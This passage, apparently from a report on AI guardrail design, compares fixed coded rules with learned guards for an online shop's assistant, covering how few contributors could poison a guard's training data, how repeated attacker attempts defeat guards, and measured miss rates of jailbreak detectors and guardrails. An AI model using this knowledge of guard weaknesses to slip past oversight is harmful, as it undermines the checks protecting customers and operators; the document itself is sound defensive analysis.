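The choice between a fixed rule and a learned guard also depends on how much feedback outsiders can supply. A fixed rule has no training data to poison. A learned guard may be safe to update if each person contributes little, as the limits on simple detectors suggest, but not if a few people can supply most of the examples on a subject. In that case, the operator can freeze the guard between releases and have staff check new training examples.

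When threats change quickly, a learned guard tends to work better than a list of forbidden patterns, provided that someone keeps the guard up to date. Changing threats matter less for rules that permit only a few known actions. Frequent product changes are a bigger problem for those rules, because each change can make them block legitimate work.

Finally, a guardrail has to be much more reliable when the harm is permanent, because an attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once. Letting through an occasional rude message may be tolerable because a moderator can delete it, but nobody can recall customer data once the agent has sent it.

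| Decision in the online shop | Can the shop state the rule? | Can it undo the harm? | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying refunds | Yes | Rarely | Fixed rule |
| Emailing customer records | Yes, with a list of recipients | No | Fixed rule, plus a learned check of the contents |
| Removing abusive messages | No | Usually | Learned guard, tested before each update |
| Advising whether a damaged camera battery is safe | No | No | Fixed handover to a trained person |

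The battery question is difficult because the shop can't write down every correct answer and can't risk a wrong one. It can avoid the problem by keeping the assistant from answering such questions at all, but it still needs a way to recognize them. A keyword list would also flag questions from customers who only want to buy a new battery. A learned guard may be better at telling them apart, but it will still miss some that it should block.

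### The best argument for each

The best guard in AgentPolicyForge let through about 8% of violations, many of which ordinary code could have caught. In tests of rule layers such as LEANGUARD, no call that broke a coded rule went through. Auditors can read the code, and repeated pushback from a customer doesn't change what it does. Where someone can write a rule for payments, deletions or access to records, there is little reason to accept a learned guard's miss rate.

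Supporters of learned guards can reply that chatbots mostly write text, and that permission rules have little control over what the text means. They can also argue that drift is a smaller risk than the gaps in many sets of rules. The frozen jailbreak detector described earlier missed 5.5% of jailbreaks after nine months, far below the 30% at which the invented rule would do better. However, Sangfor's guardrail missed 57% of requests for gambling help before its update, so a learned guard can exceed 30% immediately on a kind of harm its training didn't cover.
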